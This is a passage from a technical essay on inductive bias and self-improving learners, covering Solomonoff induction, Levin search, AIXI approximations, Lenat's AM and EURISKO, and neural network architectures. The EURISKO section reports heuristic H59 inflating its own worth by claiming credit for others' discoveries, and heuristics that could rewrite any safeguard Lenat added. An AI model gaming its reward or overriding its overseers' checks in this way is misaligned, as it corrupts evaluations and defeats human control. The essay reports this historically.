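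These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that rules them out. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but found that the stable distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring short translators to and from some reference machine leaves the problem of choosing that reference machine.

Leike and Hutter trace the failures to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its performance, averaged over time, approaches the best still attainable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the standard by entering a trap, since nothing better is attainable from there. Unrestricted access to data therefore does not correct a self-improving learner's bad prior if the prior also determines which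 data the learner collects.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method makes part of the idea computable. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains it with two programs that might solve a problem. If nobody knows which is faster, running both side by side at half speed gives the answer within twice the time of the faster one. Levin search runs all programs at once, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes a check.

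If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in time t, including the check, Levin search needs roughly 2^ℓ · t. The factor does not depend on the size of the problem, so for very large problems the search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. The constant is the trouble. Suppose the best program takes one millisecond:

| Length of the program | Slowdown | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
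| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 billion billion | 37 million years |

With a million computers, the last search would still take 37 years. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and a dozen-line merge sort would probably take a few hundred bits even in a compact language. At 200 bits, the search is slower by a factor of about 10^60.

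*The New AI* gives the search time in a more general form, t / P(p), where P(p) is the prior probability of the program. The time grows exponentially with program length because the prior contains no information about the problem except that short programs are more likely. A prior that gave the right 60-bit program a probability of one in a million would cut the search time from 37 million years to 17 minutes. But that prior would have to make other programs less likely, so finding them would take longer.

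Hutter's algorithm, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, also searches through mathematical proofs about what programs compute and how long they take, so that it spends significant time on only one fast program. Unlike Levin search, it can handle problems whose answers are hard to check. The proof search adds a fixed delay instead of multiplying the running time by a fixed factor, but *The New AI* notes that this delay may also be huge.

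### Is there a short master algorithm?

Solomonoff's definition fits on one line. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a program could be similarly short and powerful. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes on it.

For any such predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The program that generates the sequence runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction. That program is the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be at least about n bits long. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program can always print the bit that the predictor is less likely to predict.

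Legg also constructed a predictor that needs only slightly more than n bits. Most of those bits encode a single number, the count of programs of up to n bits that keep printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough symbols, and it ignores the rest. No amount of data from the sequence would reveal that number.

Another result in the same paper considerably weakens this case against a short master algorithm. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. The sequences that require a long predictor are therefore so slow to compute that nobody will ever see much of them. But the short predictor is also too slow to use. After 60 bits of data, it would need about 5 × 10^36 steps for its next guess, or more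 than 10^20 years at a billion steps per second.

Legg's argument still applies when the measure of complexity includes running time, because reversing a predicted bit takes almost no time. Any predictor that is both short and fast fails on some sequence that a short and nearly as fast program can generate. A master algorithm can be short if it is allowed to be impractically slow, but one that is both fast and fully general must be long.

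A predictor's length can come from data. Legg's predictor receives only the sequence it has to predict, while a language model's weights also hold information from a huge amount of other text. A short training program can therefore produce a very complex predictor from that text. A program that rewrites itself without outside information gains almost no complexity in this sense, because running the first version produces every later one.

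Legg's last theorem shows that, once n exceeds some limit, no particular program can be proven to learn every sequence up to complexity n. This holds in any consistent system of mathematics that can express such claims, and Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 for reasonable choices. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proven to do this. That predictor would then have a short description, which a predictor this general cannot have. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem also limits the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

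### AIXI on small games

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent that approximates AIXI directly. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent bits, and gave simpler models more weight. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the weighted average of the models' predictions exactly and quickly. Before each move, the agent samples some possible futures instead of searching them all. It needed between 250 and 25,000 samples for near-optimal play, depending on the game.

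The same agent learned eight small games without knowing their rules and came close to optimal play on all of them. It needed 5,000 rounds of experience and 0.1 seconds per move for a four-cell maze, and 25,000 rounds and 10.6 seconds per move for a game where it must listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random took 500,000 rounds. Poker with a three-card deck took 5 million, after which the agent won an average of 0.06 chips per round, about the theoretical maximum of 1/18.

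Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent still needed help with exploration. With the published settings for tic-tac-toe, it was choosing about 60 percent of its moves at random even after half a million rounds of training. Veness and colleagues had made the vote computable by leaving out nearly all the programs, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the resulting agent to cope with real images or sound, because its models look back only a short distance and would need a prohibitive amount of experience.

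### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. To minimize its average loss on this data, a predictor must imitate the mixture of programs that produced it. Training would converge to Solomonoff induction given unlimited data, ever larger caps on the programs, and a network that could represent and learn the result.

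Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and all beat a benchmark calculated from the programs that generated the sequences. That benchmark is loose because it counts only one program per sequence, while the ideal vote counts every program that fits. Errors grew with the length of the underlying program, as expected from the theory.

Transfer to 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, was modest. Grau-Moya and colleagues report "a small increase in accuracy" for Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Transformers trained directly on those tasks, or on sequences from simple random sources, did well at the training length but failed on sequences four times as long. A general method of prediction would not depend on length in that way.

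The researchers also found that changing the probabilities used to sample programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that under mild conditions such a change keeps the prior universal, because it amounts to choosing a different universal machine. Every computable source still has some weight, but the researchers' choice of probabilities determines which sources get the most.

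A trained network only ever approximates the ideal vote, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what the approximation costs. Suppose a network's average loss, totaled over the whole sequence, exceeds the ideal by at most η bits. On a source μ, its total squared error is then at most of the order of

K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ))

If η is a thousandth of a bit, the second term is about 1,000 for a source of 20 bits and about 1.1 billion for one of 40 bits. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many sources, some network that close to the ideal does this badly. If a source's opening bits have a very small probability q in the training mixture, replacing the network's next N predictions after that opening with coin flips adds at most qN bits to its average loss, so N can be enormous. On that source, however, the opening always occurs, and all N predictions are worthless.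 The factor of 2^K in Levin search's running time appears here in the number of errors.

The extra error, averaged over all sources in proportion to their weights, is only of order η, because a 40-bit source comes up about once in a trillion draws. If a new set of tasks makes no source more than C times as common as it was in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. This bound grows with C, which is a reason to train deliberately on rare tasks that matter.

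Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models may already roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, because they can learn new tasks from a few examples in their input. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends a similar view, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, because one must still ask which kinds of data a network's biases suit. Language models have one clear advantage over networks trained on random programs. People wrote most of their training data, so tasks that people care about have a high weight. A self-improving learner seeking new discoveries would often work on problems with a low weight, where good average performance guarantees very little.

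## How representation decides what search can find

Levin search can find a 20-bit program in minutes but needs millions of years for a 60-bit one, so whether a learner can find useful programs depends on how long they are in the language it searches. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, learned this from two programs he wrote. AM, from the mid-1970s, produced mathematical concepts surprisingly fast and then ran out of new ones. Lenat spent the next six years building a successor, EURISKO, and trying to explain why AM had worked at all.

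### Why AM found mathematics

AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and rating how interesting the results were. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) reports that AM produced about 300 more concepts in a couple of hours, and that about half of these were already well known in mathematics.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how AM reached two of its best discoveries. One heuristic defined a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. Some factorizations of numbers are pairs, and the numbers that factor only in this way are the primes (7 has just the divisors 1 and 7). Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case. When AM restricted addition to primes, it got the even numbers, so it conjectured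 that every even number is a sum of primes, which is roughly Goldbach's conjecture from the eighteenth century.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short yes-or-no test in the programming language Lisp. The test for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is also a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places to define lists of lists, then look for examples and patterns. Replacing only the first "set" would have given lists of sets, and replacing only the second would have given sets of lists. All three edits produce a sensible concept, although none requires knowing what a set is.

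In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat concluded that AM had actually been exploring short Lisp programs. John McCarthy built Lisp on ideas from the foundations of mathematics, so common mathematical functions are short in Lisp, and a small edit to one often produces another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke".

The language can change the hit rate enormously. Suppose every word in a definition has a hundred possible replacements, and only one of them leads to the concept AM needs next. If the change takes one word in a known place, a random replacement succeeds once in a hundred tries. If the language spreads the same idea over four words, all four replacements have to be right at once, and the rate drops to one in a hundred million.

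AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits that had worked well stopped working. Lenat gives no figures for how often edits succeeded at each length, so this explanation rests on his reading of the runs. He saw four possible fixes: new kinds of edit, better heuristics to guide the edits, a new language that would make the definitions short again, or more help from a person. He started with the heuristics.

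### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat's program AM could not invent heuristics suited to the new fields it opened up, such as number theory. In 1976 Lenat tried to fix this by having the program explore heuristics as it had explored mathematical concepts. Each heuristic had an *if* part, which gave the conditions for using it, and a *then* part, which gave the actions to take. Both parts were blocks of Lisp code, many of them more than a page long. Edits that had turned one mathematical concept into another nearly always turned good heuristics into useless or even harmful ones.

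Lenat fixed this by breaking up the lumps of code. He looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave each kind its own labeled slot. For instance, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the print commands there, and left out the details they all shared. He continued until no general *if* or *then* part remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old edits began to produce a high percentage of useful heuristics.

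The improvement came partly from shorter code and partly from the slot labels, which indicate what each slot's code is for. Entries in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts all had the same format and purpose, and a typical one took about ten seconds for each concept it defined. EURISKO could use this information to make changes that fitted the slot and to detect when something had gone wrong.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) illustrates the value of recording why each rule applies, using a program for cleaning up chemical spills. Its three rules recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, the program might replace "lime" with "lye" in all three rules. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, which only need neutralizing. It fails for sulphuric acid, because lime also turns that acid into a solid that won't dissolve, and lye does not.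 If each rule records the reason for using lime, the program can make the replacement only where neutralizing is the whole reason, so the replacement works every time.

But somebody has to supply those reasons, and Lenat noted that experts rarely state them. He also created most of the slots at first. EURISKO could add new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. While it was designing circuits, the Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device. A heuristic for overfull slots led the program to split Parts into separate slots for gates, wires and various regions of material. Lenat thought this kind of activity, though rare, was among the most important things EURISKO could do in the long run.

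### The fleet game and other results

EURISKO's most famous result came from a tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters with around ten values each, so about 10^50 ships are possible, and a fleet can include up to a hundred designs. Lenat described the game to EURISKO by adding 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long. He also gave it a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships.

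EURISKO mutated the fleets, fought simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed general rules that would favor the winning design, tested them against earlier battles, and used the rules that passed to guide further mutations. Lenat said this way of learning rules was not new. He attributed its apparent power to a representation suited to rules, to design rules and, in particular, to rules for designing these ships.

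The search took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for winning and the program 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. This is his guess about his own contribution, and he reports no run without his interventions to compare it with.

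EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Most rivals had about twenty ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. A typical first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, so the enemy ran out first. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mainly fast, unarmored ships.

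Many of the winning features exploited gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to real ships. Using the loopholes was legitimate because the aim was to win the tournament, but a search in a simulator of real naval warfare would probably have found that simulator's gaps too. A simulator also limits what a search can discover. Lenat pointed out that a program that experiments only in a simulation of Newton's physics will never find relativity.

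Hit rates in the other fields varied a good deal. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, and 200 were interesting by its own measure and on human inspection. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great minds had left little to find there, or that he had organized the mathematics in too rigid and traditional a way.

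When EURISKO designed three-dimensional circuits, it first combined regions of material and electric fields. It soon reproduced well-known devices, including the MOSFET transistor, because they were "short sentences" in that vocabulary. James Gibbons, the project's circuit expert, thought this level of description was too low, and the team switched to paths along which current flows. The search then found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought a rate of one in a billion would have made the task unsuitable for computers of the 1980s.

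### Control code and heuristic H59

EURISKO repeatedly chose a topic, a task and a heuristic, and after each it reviewed what had happened. Lenat stored this control procedure as a set of concepts so that the program could improve it. Every attempt to improve it produced bugs, which he blamed on the program's poor programming ability and its lack of a good model of learning.

Ordinary Lisp code gave similar trouble. EURISKO discovered that a fast equality test called EQ can sometimes replace a slower one called EQUAL. When it made such replacements in its own code, a few were improvements, but most were useless or introduced errors. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of parts balanced so unstably that almost any random change upsets them. EURISKO did well only with functions that he had broken into labeled slots.

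The control procedure is the most valuable part for a self-improving program to improve, but EURISKO's edits to it failed every time. The procedure was already represented as concepts, so that format alone was not enough. An editor also needs information about what the code is supposed to achieve and how a change in one place affects the rest.

Heuristic H59 was a different kind of failure, a literal case of reward hacking. EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. H59 soon reached 999, but Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. He watched it run and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

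Such tricks were hard to stop because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic was meant to delete every heuristic EURISKO had created, but EURISKO had created that one too, and it was among the first deleted.

### Did the published account explain AM?

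In *AM*, a critique of the program of the same name, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that too much AI research consisted of large, impressive programs with no clear theory behind them. They chose AM as their example because it performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. The paper, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, opens with the more general worry that a researcher's written theory may differ from what the program does, but the program's success makes the theory look credible and nobody tests it in any other way.

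AM's success may have come partly from its short Lisp definitions or from Lenat's choice of starting concepts, and not only from its heuristics. Lenat himself thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given the program *bags*, collections that can contain the same item twice. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication, so Lenat had done part of the work before the program started.

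Lenat and Brown replied in the same journal issue with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which developed their conference paper of the same title (Lenat and Brown, 1983). They argued that representation has a crucial role in forming theories and asked where the meaning of AM's concepts "really resides". Asking this concedes a good deal to the critics, since it allows that some of the meaning was in Lisp or in the people who read the output.

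Their explanation of AM is plausible, but a proper test would apply the same edits to the same concepts in two languages and compare the hit rates. The change from 60 lines to 3 comes close to such a comparison, but Lenat also changed the heuristics, the control procedure and the subjects the program explored over the same six years.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its behavior but a methodological failure, because nobody had followed up by studying why it succeeded and failed. Haase, by contrast, praised Lenat for going back to an old program's problems, which AI researchers seldom did. Both have a point. Lenat did go back, but he built a much larger program instead of running controlled experiments on the first one.

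For decades, outsiders could not run those experiments on EURISKO because Lenat did not share its source code. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer called White_Flame found the code for AM and EURISKO in a Stanford archive. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

### Haase's diagnosis

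Ken Haase partly rebuilt both programs at MIT and developed his own, CYRANO. He thought a discovery program must be able to build further discoveries from its new concepts, and that AM's most impressive step did not meet this requirement.

In that step, a heuristic called CANONIZE produced the concept of numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal and a looser one for whether they have the same length. CANONIZE searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would be equal, and found that it could replace every item with the same symbol, T. A list of three animals and a list of three colors both become T, T, T. Lenat named the resulting concept "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication on it.

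CANONIZE never worked again because it could recognize only a few simple ways in which lists differ, such as the order of their items, and a row of identical symbols has no further structure of that kind. Haase also pointed out that AM had produced only a sample list for each length. Lenat added the idea that each sample stands for all lists of its length when he chose the name.

In CYRANO, the number three is the class of all lists with three items. A program can compare such classes and group them further, for instance by their remainders after division by some number. Haase expected CYRANO to do this eventually, but it had not yet done so when he wrote. He had therefore shown why AM's version stopped, without showing that his own would continue.

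Reusing concepts also makes the search larger. If each new concept combines at most two old ones, a hundred starting concepts allow about 10,000 pairs, which a computer can check one by one. If each round reuses all the results of the previous one, the second round has about 100 million pairs and the third has 10^16. Haase admitted that he had little idea how to prune this search. A program has to discard enough combinations to keep the search manageable without losing concepts that would only become useful later.

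### Bloat and AutoML-Zero

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized in the early 1990s, evolves programs by mutating them and swapping pieces between the more successful ones. The programs usually grow much faster than they improve and fill up with code that has no effect, such as instructions that add zero. Researchers call this *bloat*. AM's definitions also got longer, but because they expressed more complicated ideas.

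Useless code can help a program's descendants survive. If 180 of a program's 200 instructions do nothing, a random change to one instruction affects its behavior at most one time in ten, so its descendants usually keep its good score. But changes that might have improved the program are just as likely to land in the useless code. In the late 1990s, William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered a more general explanation for why programs grow. Many more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior, so a search that selects only for behavior tends to drift toward long programs. A common remedy is to penalize length, an inductive bias added by hand.

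In 2020, Real, Liang and colleagues measured how rare good programs can be in a language with few built-in tools for the task. Their system, *AutoML-Zero*, searched for complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. Each candidate had one routine to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The researchers deliberately left out ready-made machine learning tools such as derivatives.

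Even for very simple tasks, acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in 10^12 random candidates. At 10,000 candidates a second, a random search would take about three years to find one. This gives some idea of how hard search is without heuristics like EURISKO's, though the rate can't be compared directly with EURISKO's one in 500, which counts only candidates that its heuristics had already made plausible.

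Evolution did better than random search, and its advantage grew as good algorithms became rarer. Starting from empty programs, it found small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This was a striking result for a search with so little built in. Still, vectors and matrices are the natural language for neural networks, and the network would have been much longer, and so much harder to find, if the search had been able to handle only one number at a time. (Language models now propose useful programs far more often than random mutation does, but they have learned from a great deal of human code.)

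### Fractured representations

How a neural network represents what it has learned may affect how easily it can learn more. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2025 that standard training can leave a network with a *fractured entangled representation*, even when its outputs are perfect. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if features that ought to be separate depend on the same weights.

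Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its color. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the site bred variations of them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. Each internal unit also produces a value for every point, so they could display its output as an image.

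The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but differed greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, units reflected the skull's symmetry, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the regularities were broken up, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Testing only the output cannot reveal this difference. It matters to a learner that builds on what it already has, because small changes to the Picbreeder network produce more useful variations.

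The comparison has obvious weaknesses. A network trained on one picture of a skull gets no evidence that mouths open, so nothing in its training favors a separate control for the mouth. Picbreeder's visitors also chose among variations at every step, which favors networks whose variations look sensible to people. The difference may therefore come from how those people selected images rather than from a general fault in gradient descent.

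Inspecting one unit or weight at a time can mislead too, because a network may represent an idea cleanly as a combination of many units. Large networks also train on millions of varied examples, which may push them to reuse the same parts for related things. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis, and pictures from very small networks aren't enough to confirm or refute it. A fairer experiment would train networks on many related pictures, make small random changes to each network, and count how many of the results are still sensible pictures, which would give a hit rate like AM's.

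## Where neural networks get their inductive bias

Designers build some of a neural network's inductive bias into its architecture, and earlier training leaves some in the weights. Brains also inherit some from evolution. Few networks get their bias the way Picbreeder's did, from people choosing among pictures. A self-improving learner could in principle acquire a bias that comes from data on its own, but one that came from an engineer, or from hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, may be much harder to get.

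### What a convolution assumes

For a gray image of 32 by 32 pixels, a *fully connected* layer with one unit per pixel has about a million weights, because every unit has its own weight for every pixel. A *convolutional* layer with the same number of units has only nine weights, because each unit takes input only from the three-by-three square of pixels around its position, and all units share the same weights.

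With the pixels in a single row, a general layer computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j and yᵢ is the output of unit i. A convolution requires Wᵢⱼ to depend only on the distance and direction from i to j, and to be zero unless the two are neighbors. If the image moves five pixels to the right, the outputs also move five pixels to the right and otherwise stay the same, except at the edges. A network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner can therefore detect one anywhere, while a fully connected network would need examples of ears in every position. Later layers usually keep only the average or the largest output in each neighborhood, which gradually discards the information about where the ear was.

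The assumption that the same features are useful everywhere in an image is sometimes wrong. Facebook's 2014 DeepFace system first rotated every face into a standard pose, so the eyes were always in the same place. Several of its layers therefore used separate weights for each location in the image.

A transformer assumes less. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the *Vision Transformer* in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into lists of numbers, including a "query" q and a "key" k. In each layer, patch i gives patch j the weight

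aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists, and then averages information from all patches using these weights. The network computes queries and keys in the same way for every patch, so it still shares some weights across positions. But nothing in the formula favors nearby patches over distant ones. Without further information, scrambling the patches would make no difference to what the network can find out about the image. The designers therefore add a learned list of numbers for each position. These lists start out random, and training has to discover which positions are neighbors.

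Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks on datasets of different sizes, then tested both on ImageNet. With 1.3 million training images, the convolutional networks won, and a large transformer (76.5 percent correct) did worse than a smaller one (77.9). With 14 million, the transformers had roughly caught up. With 303 million, the best transformer scored 88.6 percent, compared with 87.5 for the best convolutional network, and used about a quarter as much computation.

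Later work supports the view that convolution helps with small datasets, but not that it gets in the way with large ones. *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner et al., 2021) found that random changes to the training images, combined with other measures against overfitting and more computing, could improve a transformer about as much as training it on ten times as much data. Cropping a photograph in different places and keeping the label "dog" also teaches a network that position doesn't matter, so some of the bias had moved from the architecture to the data. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) then tested convolutional networks trained on about four billion images. They matched transformers that had used similar amounts of computing, so the built-in bias had not limited their performance at that scale. The best scored 90.4 percent on ImageNet.

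### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Protein folding is a harder test, because experiments have determined only a few hundred thousand structures. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, had a lot of geometry built in. It kept a record for every pair of amino acids in the protein and updated each record using the records that linked the pair to every third amino acid, since the distances A to B and B to C limit the distance A to C. It also had a component whose results did not depend on the molecule's orientation. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the built-in treatment of rotation and instead rotated the training examples at random, but it kept the three-way updates.

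Wang and colleagues (2025) at Apple dropped the triangles too. Their *SimpleFold* uses ordinary transformer blocks, with up to 3 billion parameters, and came close to the specialized systems on standard tests, though AlphaFold 2 remained ahead. But nearly all of the roughly nine million structures SimpleFold trained on were predictions by earlier folding models, so the geometry left out of its architecture had helped to produce its training data. SimpleFold shows that a plain network can absorb this structure, but not that it could have found it from the experimental data alone.

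Two other comparisons avoid this problem. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared transformers with and without built-in rotation symmetry at predicting how solid objects move and collide. The plain network became as data-efficient as the symmetric one when it was trained on randomly rotated examples for enough passes, but the symmetric network did better at every amount of computing tested. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (Kreiman et al., 2025) found that a plain transformer could predict the energies of molecules, and the forces on their atoms, about as well as a leading specialized network that used the same amount of computing. The transformer had no built-in assumption that nearby atoms matter more, but it learned to give less attention to distant ones.

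Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument against built-in structure, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision kept building in what they knew about the subject. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a much larger scale. He wanted researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

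Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied to Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image recognition, a prominent success of deep learning, depended on convolutions, which people had designed to deal with position. People were still using their ingenuity, but on the architecture and training data instead of the features. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as quickly as it had. Sutton's essay mentions that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how much that exception should count.

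The evidence since then suggests separating two claims that the essay combines. A built-in bias might have the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. For instance, if it is worth ten times as many examples and the supply of examples doubles every year, a learner without the bias reaches the same performance a little over three years later. Or the bias might limit how well a learner can ever perform, so that a learner without it eventually does better and stays ahead. Sutton's examples are mostly of the second kind, such as chess programs full of rules about good positions. Convolution and rotation symmetry look more like the first kind. They determine what a learner can ignore, and this stays correct however much data it has, while a rule about good chess positions is only roughly right to begin with.

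General models have continued to move into fields that already had specialized designs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's report that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for robots. This claim comes from the model's developer, and some specialized systems may still do better.

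It is unclear whether language models support Sutton's argument at all, and he has doubts himself. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### Turning earlier data into a prior

Suppose a learner has opened a hundred bags of marbles. About half held only black marbles, and the rest held only white ones. It now draws one black marble from a new bag. It is almost certain that the next one will be black, because the earlier bags taught it that marbles in the same bag share a color. A learner without that experience, which considered every proportion of black marbles equally likely, would give the next one a two-thirds chance of being black.

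*Pretraining* gives a network an inductive bias. Training on one large body of data sets the weights from which training on a new task starts. The network can then learn a rule from a few examples if the rule requires only small changes to those weights, but needs many more examples for other rules. *Meta-learning* optimizes for this directly by adjusting the learner until it learns new tasks quickly.

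The clearest case is TabPFN, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025). This network predicts missing values in one column of a table, such as which patients have a disease. Hollmann and colleagues trained it on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, assigns a random function to each link, feeds random noise through the graph, and records some of the quantities as columns. The program then hides some entries in one column, and TabPFN learns to predict them from the rest of the table.

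Training minimizes the average of −ln q(y | x, D), where D is the visible part of the table, x is a row with a hidden entry y, and q is the probability that the network gives to the correct value. As with the networks trained on random programs, the best possible predictor averages the predictions of every process that could have produced the data, here the causal processes that could have produced D, each weighted by its prior probability. The researchers specified this prior by writing a program that samples from it, so they didn't need to write it as a formula.

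TabPFN reads a new table's labeled and unlabeled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning on each table. This is strong evidence that a learned prior can replace a lot of search. But people chose the kinds of causes, functions and noise in the program that generated its training tables, so much of their knowledge of real tables went into it.

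The earlier data can be even further from the task. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues briefly trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In one artificial language, brackets of different kinds nest inside one another, as in "( [ ] )". In another, each kind must balance but different kinds may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". A one-billion-parameter model that started on brackets needed 33 percent fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) to reach the same loss on ordinary text as a model that didn't, and it generalized better on tests of grammar. The brackets helped more than the same amount of additional English would have.

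Brackets contain no facts and no vocabulary, so the model must have gained something like a bias toward matching an item with a much earlier one. The researchers found that some of the components that had learned to match brackets were still important for grammar later. The English training set had only about 1.6 billion tokens. Leading models train on thousands of times as much, so this head start may matter much less for them.

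A learning rule can also come from data. Researchers usually write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), a second network produces it. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs lists of numbers that have no fixed meaning. The second network reads what the agent did, what it predicted and what reward followed, and outputs targets that the agent adjusts itself toward. The researchers ran many agents at once and repeatedly adjusted the second network so that the agents would earn more reward after learning.

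*Disco57*, the rule they discovered using 57 Atari games, beat the best published hand-designed rules on those games. It also did very well on another set of games not used to discover it. A rule discovered using 57 simple grid worlds instead was much worse at Atari. Each rule got its bias from the environments used to discover it, and the simple worlds produced a poor one. Some parts of the setup stayed fixed. People chose the games, the form of the agent's outputs and the method for improving the second network, and the games came with a score.

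### What fits in a genome

A child has probably heard fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while large language models train on trillions. People therefore often suppose that evolution gave the child a very strong prior, but the size of the genome limits that prior.

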